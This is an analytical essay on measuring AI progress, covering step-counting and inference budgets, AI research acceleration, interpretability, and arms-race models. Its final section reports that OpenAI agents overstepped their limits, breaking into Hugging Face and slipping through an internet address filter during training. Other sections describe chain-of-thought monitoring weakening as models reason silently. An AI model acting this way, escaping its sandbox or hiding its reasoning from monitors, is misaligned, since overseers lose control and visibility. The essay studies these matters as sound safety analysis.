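Counting the steps a model completes shows its progress doubling while complete break-ins are still rare, whereas recording only complete break-ins shows almost nothing at first, then a jump from 12 to 67 per cent. Researchers often call an ability emergent when it seems to appear suddenly in larger models, and Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, note that nonlinear scoring can create this appearance. The UK institute partly avoids this problem on one network, The Last Ones, by dividing the attack into 32 steps and recording the share a model completes.

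The owner of a real network still cares about the complete break-in. An attacker who gets through 19 steps out of 20 may steal nothing, so the danger can increase suddenly even when the attacker's skill has improved steadily. Counting completed steps gives a signal before that happens.

The same arithmetic helps explain why time horizons grow exponentially. A model with a 0.90 chance of completing each step has an even chance of completing about 6.6 steps in a row. With a 0.98 chance, the number is about 34. When errors are rare, halving the failure rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish half the time. If developers halve the failure rate at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at the same intervals.

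Real steps are not independent, and a model can often recover from a mistake. If a model with a 0.90 chance of completing each step notices every failure and retries that step once, its chance rises to 0.99 for each step and 82 per cent for the whole 20-step task. But retrying uses computing power, and the people who run a test decide how much to allow.

### How large was the test budget?

A model that needs two million tokens to solve a problem will score zero if the test stops it after one million, the same score as a model that could never solve it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues studied how often such limits matter. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They also used earlier data from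 two sets of hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models.

Evaluators typically allow 64,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. McFadyen and colleagues allowed five million. A model that ran out of room could replace its earlier work with a summary. It could also submit up to 999 answers. The researchers told the model whether each answer was correct in one condition, and only that the answer had been saved in the other. They removed the exam's multiple-choice questions because a model could have solved them by trying every option.

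Larger budgets substantially improved results in several areas, including hacking and mathematics. The gains were smaller on some other benchmarks, so a low score doesn't always underestimate a model's capability. With large budgets, newer models generally scored higher than older ones because they solved harder tasks and were more reliable. A regulator who gave every new model the same small budget could therefore miss a growing part of the progress.

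McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of scores at different budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, nobody has yet found the model's limit. They used simple methods that work on any benchmark, so a skilled user could get higher scores from the same models. Some samples were also small. The mathematics benchmark had only 12 problems, so solving one more would raise the score by about eight percentage points.

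Telling a model whether each answer is correct makes some tests unrealistically easy, since a doctor can't try 999 diagnoses on a patient. Such feedback is more realistic in tests of hacking, because an attacker finds out whether each attempt worked. The limited test may therefore fairly measure a model's usefulness in a hospital but badly understate what a well-funded criminal could do with it.

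### Two laboratories measure their own research

AI that does AI research could speed up progress in every other capability, so a good measure of it would be especially valuable. OpenAI published a measure in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October, AI agents completed unaided an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks from OpenAI staff that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October that its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate and that AI had not significantly sped up its progress.

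These results are compatible because OpenAI measured how much work agents can do and Google DeepMind measured how fast its models improve. If agents did 46 per cent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go at most about 1.85 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.46)). The gain would be smaller if people had to check the agents' work or wait for computing power to run experiments. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

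OpenAI's figure also depends on which tasks its researchers hand over. Its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. If agents did only these two kinds of work, increasing monitoring's share from zero to 39 per cent would raise their overall success rate from 25 to 46 per cent, even if the agents hadn't improved. Researchers could also hand over harder tasks as they came to trust the agents, and the success rate could then stay flat while the agents improved. An outsider would need results on a fixed set of tasks to tell whether the agents had improved.

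A moderate speed-up could go unnoticed in Google DeepMind's index. Suppose an index normally rises one point a month and progress becomes 50 per cent faster. After six months the latest model would be three points above the old trend, less than half the width of the interval Epoch AI gave for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 4 Argon did score above Google DeepMind's trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

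Data from OpenAI and Google do give a reason for caution about time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses models' scores on the Epoch index to predict the length of real research task that agents can complete 80 per cent of the time, then compares this with the length they complete inside each company. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Some gap is to be expected, because METR's human testers lack an employee's background knowledge and so take longer on each task, and because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic marking. But a gap this large means that a week on METR's scale is a poor guide to how much of a researcher's week an agent could take over.

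Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and concluded that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could support the view that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. The evidence for a faster pace came largely from unreleased Anthropic models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

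The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a danger threshold for the rate of progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it applies only if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in early November that it might be about to reach this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already reached it. METR's range is wide enough to be consistent with either view.

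Outsiders can also run experiments without a company's permission. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone worked on the same task, the comparison doesn't depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over to AI. But it covers only one task, and METR could not have run it independently on a model that Anthropic had kept for its own staff.

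## Do interpretable systems make progress easier to see?

All the tests described so far measure only a model's outputs. Researchers can also study its internals. An AI model is a neural network, and mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computations its parameters, called weights, perform. If an ability develops inside a network before it affects the network's behaviour, internal measurements could give an earlier warning than any test of outputs.

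Being able to inspect a system doesn't guarantee such a warning, because the field's next advance may happen in a different kind of system. Conventional chess programs judged positions by handwritten rules, and a programmer could read every one. Reading them gave no hint of AlphaZero, which in 2017 learned chess by playing against itself and overtook the best conventional program. Internal measurements can only reveal abilities that form gradually in the network being measured.

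### A network that learned to add

The clearest evidence comes from a network small enough to understand almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to do addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock numbered 0 to 112, so 100 plus 50 makes 37.

The network trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or 30 per cent, and was tested on the rest. It made 40,000 passes, or epochs, through the training set. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, which means it had memorised the answers. Then, after about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent.

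Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking." Zhao and Ren distinguish it from the apparent jumps caused by scoring, because the delay occurs while a single network is being trained.

To explain the jump, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number at an angle on a circle, so adding two numbers means turning through one angle and then the other. It stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as:

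cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers, and w is 2πk/113, where the whole number k sets how many times the clock's 113 hours wrap around the circle. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

With only one circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. When k = 14, for example, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is eight too high scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is eight too high scores only about 1.4.

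Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output and measuring its loss, a penalty that is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. Deleting any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

They then re-examined the training run using two new measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only the five key frequencies, so it falls as the circle method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

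| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circle method forms | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The circle method was forming for about 8,000 epochs while the test results showed no sign of it. The results improved sharply only during the cleanup, when the network dropped its memorised answers. The training procedure penalised large weights, and the circle method needed smaller weights than memorisation did. Without that penalty or something similar, the networks' test results never made this sharp improvement.

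This supports the hypothesis, but it falls well short of a warning system. Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished network before they could define their measures, so nobody could have used them to forecast the jump the first time. They also had no equivalent of a danger level, so although the falling restricted loss showed that a new method was forming, they couldn't predict when it would take over. The analysis took a lot of manual work, even though the network was tiny and its single task has a neat mathematical solution.

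### What carries over to larger models

Internal changes also come before improvements in performance in some language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes experiments by Chen and colleagues (2024) on models that learn by filling in missing words. Components that track grammatical links between words appeared before the models improved on a grammar test, and suppressing those components delayed the improvement. Similarly, Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that the machinery for recalling facts formed while performance was flat, and that performance then improved quickly.

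In other cases, inspecting a model's internals doesn't reveal progress any earlier than ordinary tests do. Induction heads are components that help a model continue a repeated pattern. After "A B C A B", they find the earlier "A B" and predict "C". In the models that Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied, induction heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The models became much better at using earlier text during the same period, so ordinary tests would have shown the change at about the same time.

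Almost all of this evidence comes from researchers studying a finished mechanism and then looking for it in copies of the model saved earlier in training. Barez and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative findings on grokking apply to training large language models. A more general measure, the local learning coefficient, estimates how freely the weights can change without making the model worse. It doesn't require anyone to understand the finished mechanism first, and it shifts when known structures form. But researchers have only matched those shifts to events afterwards, and have not yet used them to predict one.

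Some of the best forecasts don't involve looking inside the model. Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which makes an ability appear in weaker models than usual, and measured how this effect grew with the amount of extra training. They could then predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. At the rate the largest training runs are growing, that gives roughly a year's warning, half of what the government in the earlier example needs.

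Measurements of a model's internal activity have worked better for the narrower task of helping to predict whether a further round of training will make the model misbehave in unrelated situations. That is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show how close the field is to a new capability.

Outsiders would also find an internal metric hard to check, because they would need access to the weights at many points during training. A company with reason to guard its finished model has at least as much reason to guard the unfinished versions. Unless developers grant that access, a company can use an internal metric as a warning, but no one else can use it to follow the company's progress.

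### What models write down

Many current models work through a problem in ordinary language before they answer. A person or another AI system can read this chain of thought far more easily than they can inspect the model's weights. The chain of thought can also show how far a model got on a task it failed, much as counting completed steps does.

Researchers from several competing laboratories jointly argued for preserving the ability to monitor AI models' written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described such monitoring as promising but imperfect, since some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed. They also thought this ability might be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their design decisions would affect it.

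Early evidence was fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) found that leading models had little control over what their reasoning contained. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, November 2026) was less reassuring. Better pretraining makes models more capable of reasoning without writing it down, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they do write. Neither ability perfectly indicates how well people can monitor a model, but Wang and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

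The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in December. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Loss of Oversight*, which the institute published in May and based partly on 25 expert interviews, had already warned that this was likely. The December technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some changes came faster than the institute had anticipated. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, earlier models working without written steps could solve only mathematics problems that would take a strong student up to about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take the student about 40 minutes.

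The pretraining improvements that help models reason silently are easy to measure, so measurable progress can come with reasoning that is harder to see. Developers use perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity as a shared metric for comparing developers and informing safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own figures, while describing the process that produces a model's intelligence as "less interpretable" than conventional software design.

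Outsiders would want measurements of pretraining loss because they can show when progress speeds up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. But OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test or compare the results with another company's.

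A regulator tracking perplexity could therefore see rapid progress while becoming less able to see how the models reason. A forum post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), asks every leading developer to publish, as OpenAI has done, how perplexity relates to the length of the problems its models can solve without writing out their reasoning. Outsiders might then be able to predict when written reasoning would stop being a useful guide.

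For now, researchers outside a company often can't read its models' reasoning. According to Ansari, in May 2026 OpenAI gave users summaries of its models' reasoning and withheld the original text, and several Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default. Outside researchers may therefore have to infer a change from other evidence. In September, some of them said that Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) points out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

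*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a more systematic form of reporting. It treats monitoring as a sequence of five conditions that must all hold, and gives each an indicator that developers could disclose. If several indicators worsened together, the earliest condition in the sequence that no longer held would show where monitoring first failed.

Developers may also be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its final output. This improved monitoring in all three test models whose reasoning had become less informative, and also in models that had not been degraded. These experiments don't show that the method would work on a leading model that has much less need to write its reasoning down.

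### Building systems to be inspected

Some researchers would rather design systems for inspection from the start than hope that existing ones stay readable. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the London company Conjecture, proposes a system that would solve problems in steps resembling human reasoning and confine opaque machine learning to parts as small as possible. Unlike whole brain emulation, it would copy the way people reason rather than a particular brain. Its builders would also limit its abilities so that they knew beforehand what it could and could not do.

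The natural measure of progress would be the range of work the system could do in steps people can follow. This would be more informative than a test score, because each new ability would come with an explanation of how it works. But the proposal included no agreed way to measure that range, no working system and no estimate of how much capability a developer would give up.

A chain of thought gave developers a rough version of what Conjecture wanted by splitting a hard problem into readable steps. But as the underlying models improved, they could do more of the work inside a single step. Developers of a cognitive emulation built from such models would also face pressure to let each opaque part do more, because this could make the system faster.

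*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, proposes a different approach that may not require people to understand the AI itself. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. The AI may act only if its plan passes this verification.

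Here, progress would mean stronger guarantees over a wider range of situations. This is a metric of safety, so it wouldn't tell anyone how soon a dangerous capability would arrive elsewhere. It also depends on the world model. If ε is the proven bound on the probability of harm and δ is the chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, then:

probability of harm ≤ ε + δ

If the proven bound ε is one in a million and the chance δ of a serious error in the world model is 1 per cent, the overall bound is still about 1 per cent. Better automated provers can reduce ε but not δ.

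The approach looks most practical where engineers already have good equations, as they do for electricity grids. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme to develop the tools. An AI that had to verify every action could act only in situations its world model covered. This would rule out most of what people now ask of a general assistant, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much would be lost.

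Weight-sparse training is a more modest design, and the extra compute it needs can be roughly estimated. Barez and colleagues include it among the methods that make a network interpretable by design. It forces most of a network's connections to zero, which leaves fewer for researchers to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used it to isolate small, understandable mechanisms for simple tasks. Their models needed at least a hundred times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. If compute grew fourfold a year, a developer who needed a hundred times as much would reach each level of capability about 3.3 years later than a rival training ordinary models.

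### Does understanding also speed up AI?

Research that explains how an ability forms could help developers anticipate it, but it may also help them produce it sooner. In a small example from the work on induction heads, Olsson and colleagues used their understanding of the mechanism to build one of its steps directly into the network's design. Single-layer models then learned to use earlier text in a way that they otherwise never do, and in deeper models the jump in this ability came earlier in training.

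The usual reply is that AI has advanced mostly without such understanding. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data, neither of which came from studying the inner workings of a trained network. Interpretability can also be used to keep a model from gaining an ability. O'Brien and colleagues (2026) filtered text related to biological hazards out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, and the models did not learn the targeted knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026) used interpretability tools to select individual tokens for removal, which reduced useful abilities less than removing whole documents did.

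This reply is more convincing about the past than the future. Interpretability has contributed little to capability partly because it has explained so little about large models. If it could show months in advance that an important ability was forming, it would probably also suggest how to speed up the process. Developers could limit that risk by giving regulators the readings and keeping the explanation of the mechanism confidential. Regulators would still need some way to check that the readings meant what the developer claimed.

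## Do governments and rivals use the warning well?

Rivals who follow a progress metric may use it to decide how many precautions they can take without falling behind. If this reduces precautions enough, a measurable route could be more dangerous than a hidden one, even if the metric is accurate and anyone can check it.

### When rivals know where they stand

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model of a race to build powerful AI to study this danger. Each team has a capability x between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

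A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger µ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, that µ is 2 and that e is 1. The winner's safety then depends on what the teams know:

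- If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, each expects an even chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly makes a team more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. With these numbers the two effects balance at s = 1, so both teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.
- If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is s = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. The stronger team chooses 0.75, wins, and causes a disaster 25 per cent of the time.
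- If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker one can win by setting its safety more than 0.3 below its rival's, because 0.3 is the gap between them. To make this not worth trying, the stronger team has to cut its own safety to the gap divided by e, which is 0.3. The risk is 70 per cent.

By contrast, knowing about a large gap lowers the risk. If the capabilities were 1.8 and 0.6, the weaker team couldn't win even if it took no precautions, so the stronger team could take every precaution. If the stronger team knew only its own capability, it would choose a safety level of 0.9 and run a 10 per cent risk.

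The table averages over all possible pairs of capabilities, using the formulas from the paper.

| Importance of skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The paper's main conclusion is that information increases the danger, but the last row is an exception. When enmity is fairly low and cutting corners matters a lot, it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

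Ignorance is safest in every row, which is a problem for anyone who wants to favour measurable routes. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which methods would work. A good progress metric ends this ignorance even if a team keeps its figures secret, because the team itself still learns how much progress it has made.

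However, the model has no regulator who could act on the same information, and its teams can't negotiate. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would in equilibrium, but acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust this requires. The model therefore includes the harm information can do but leaves out its main benefit.

### How much is a small lead worth?

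In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, then:

chance that the first state wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, and m is the race's decisiveness. When m is 0, each side has an equal chance of winning. As m grows, even a tiny lead makes victory almost certain.

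When luck plays a large part in who wins, cutting corners helps little, so close rivals stay careful even when they know they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is then safer than private information, mainly because some states learn that they are too far apart to bother racing. When small leads decide the race, private information is safer. In the case they plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the change comes at m = 6, where a state that is ahead by a tenth of the range of capabilities wins about 70 per cent of the time.

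Disclosure is most dangerous when rivals are closely matched and hostile, and a small lead is nearly enough to win. The leading AI companies are closely matched, with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic about five points apart on Epoch AI's index. But they have repeatedly overtaken one another, so a small lead has not yet been decisive. A small lead would matter far more if AI that automates research let the leader pull away.

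Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which either state can cause a disaster, even if it loses. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This version seems closer to AI, where any company can have an accident during training, whether or not it finishes first.

The history of the atomic bomb gives some support to the idea that certainty intensifies a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the critical mass of uranium-235 ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates were good enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it responded to this clearer picture of the danger by speeding up the work and greatly increasing its spending. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would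 have been reason enough to do so.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the United States would believe it was far behind and give way. That December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles about a year after the first became operational, and 500 a year or two after that. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately expected hundreds as early as 1959.

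These forecasts relied heavily on estimates of Soviet industrial capacity because nobody could count the missiles already built. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In March 1961, two months after taking office, he asked Congress for money to speed up the missile submarine programme and double Minuteman missile production capacity.

American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960. By September 1961, the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the actual figures for 1961 at 4 Soviet missiles and 40 American ones.

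The correct count ended the scare but not the build-up, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles. The historian Desmond Ball attributes the size of the force largely to bargaining between the defence secretary, Congress and the Air Force, which wanted many more missiles.

Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the case as support for their model. The United States did not know Soviet capabilities, thought it was behind and raced. That explanation fits the years before 1961 but fits the later years poorly. The model implies that the United States should have relaxed once it knew it had a large lead, but it went on to increase its number of missiles 25-fold. One reason may be that the model describes a race to be first with a new technology, while by then the two countries were racing to have more of an existing one.

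The count did not calm the Soviets either. In October 1961 the Pentagon publicly described how far ahead the United States was, and within a year Khrushchev was shipping shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Some historians see this partly as a cheap way to narrow the gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, presents a related model that allows for such behaviour. In that model, a large gap lowers the risk between moderate rivals but raises it between bitter ones.

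Still, the satellites did more good than harm. The worst signal was a false forecast that nobody could check, which had pushed the United States to build missiles against an arsenal that barely existed. The satellites later made it possible to agree on limits for launchers.

### Metrics that attract money

A metric can also change how many people join a race and how much they spend. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest to label photographs. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Everyone had used the same photographs and scoring, so the result was hard to dispute. Google bought the three researchers' company within months, and other contestants soon switched to neural networks.

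Scaling laws go further, because they tell investors what they'll get for money they haven't yet spent. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found in 2020 that a language model's loss (its average error in predicting text) falls smoothly as training compute grows:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

By this formula, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. A company that can make such predictions takes much less risk when it pays for a very large run. A scientist with a promising idea but no such formula has a harder time raising the same money.

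Extra investment shortens the warning. In the earlier example of a metric growing fourfold a year, the government had sixteen months to spare. If the metric's predictability attracted enough money to raise growth to sevenfold a year, the government would have about four months to spare.

Nobody knows how large this effect has been. Useful products would have attracted money to AI without any published curve, and companies could have found the curves privately. The effect also helps people who want progress to be visible, because investors guided by a compute curve fund data centres, which outsiders can see, rather than a search for methods that don't need them.

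The same trade-off applies to perplexity, the shared metric that Pachocki proposed. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki has also urged rival laboratories to agree on safety limits. If every company published its perplexity on the same text, regulators could tell when a model was approaching a limit, but each company would also know exactly how far it was behind its rivals.

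### Would anyone recognise the alarm?

The danger discussed so far is that people react to the signal in the wrong way, but in 2017 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that they would not react at all. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a psychology experiment from the 1960s, in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for students sitting with two actors who ignored it.

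Yudkowsky concludes that the main job of a fire alarm is social. Smoke is better evidence of a fire, but an alarm lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He claims that advanced AI has no equivalent, because no test result or product will create general agreement that it is near. Until very late, people who want to wait will be able to point to something AI still can't do.

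He adds that even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 per cent, and three years later he was in charge of the first one.

These examples are better evidence about forecasts than about alarms. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in 2021 that people often act on a danger as evidence accumulates, without any single signal that makes worrying respectable. If so, people may respond even without an alarm, though the response might be slow.

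### A clear signal and a slow response

Few metrics are as good as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Charles David Keeling began measuring it at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, and stations around the world now confirm the trend. No country can hide the total, and governments don't seriously dispute the numbers.

| Year | What happened | Carbon dioxide (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
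| 1958 | Keeling's measurements began | 315 |
| 1965 | Scientific advisers warned the US president | 320 |
| 1992 | Countries signed a climate treaty without binding limits on emissions | 356 |
| 1997 | The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits for richer countries | 364 |
| 2015 | Nearly every country adopted the Paris Agreement | 401 |
| 2024 | | 425 |

Annual emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 per cent higher in 2024 than in 1990. The measurements had an effect, since climate policy helped make solar and wind power cheap, but a clear warning did little to change who paid for cutting emissions. A country that cuts its emissions bears the cost itself and shares the benefit with everyone, much like a team that takes precautions in a race.

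Governments responded much faster to the damage to the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in May 1985, and countries agreed to limit the chemicals responsible in September 1987. Negotiations had begun before the hole was reported, and its cause was still uncertain when countries reached the agreement. Agreement was easier because a few companies made most of the chemicals and expected to sell substitutes. AI also has few producers, but people want it much as they want fossil fuels.

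AI also leaves much less time for delay. Between 1958 and the 1992 treaty, the carbon dioxide concentration rose by 13 per cent. The compute used in the largest AI training runs rises by that much in about a month if it grows fourfold a year.

### What made OpenAI stop?

AI companies have tried to avoid long arguments over each new signal by deciding in advance what they will do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

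This is a practical answer to Yudkowsky, because people only have to agree that a particular model has passed a particular test, not that advanced AI is near. But OpenAI writes the thresholds, judges the results and decides on the response. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

The Critical level had its first real use in 2026, when a measured capability led to stronger safeguards, as the framework intended. On 7 August OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached that level in hacking, and began to monitor all of Astra's use of tools. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

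By then OpenAI had already stopped some of its work several times, mostly for other reasons.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Paused access to an internal model built for long tasks | Failures that its tests had not captured |
| July | Paused the use of leading models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
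| Announced 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release; kept its largest planned run on hold | The break-in, and early evidence about Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent reached the internet during training |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company turned the failures into new tests before restoring limited access. The company developed this metric after the incident.

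The break-in at Hugging Face also exposed a gap in the framework. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI never planned to release. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so no model had crossed the threshold that requires safeguards during development when the break-in happened. The agents had used an internal software service to pass messages and get online. That service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

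The August pause is the best evidence that metrics matter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in, the evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in the company's research. It also reports drawbacks, including monitoring that used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. But no outsider can tell whether OpenAI would have paused because of the evidence about Astra alone.

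The September pause had a clearer cause. OpenAI had given an agent a search task that used a stored copy of the web, but the agent found a gap in the internet address filter and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted that its safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the security upgrades that followed the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

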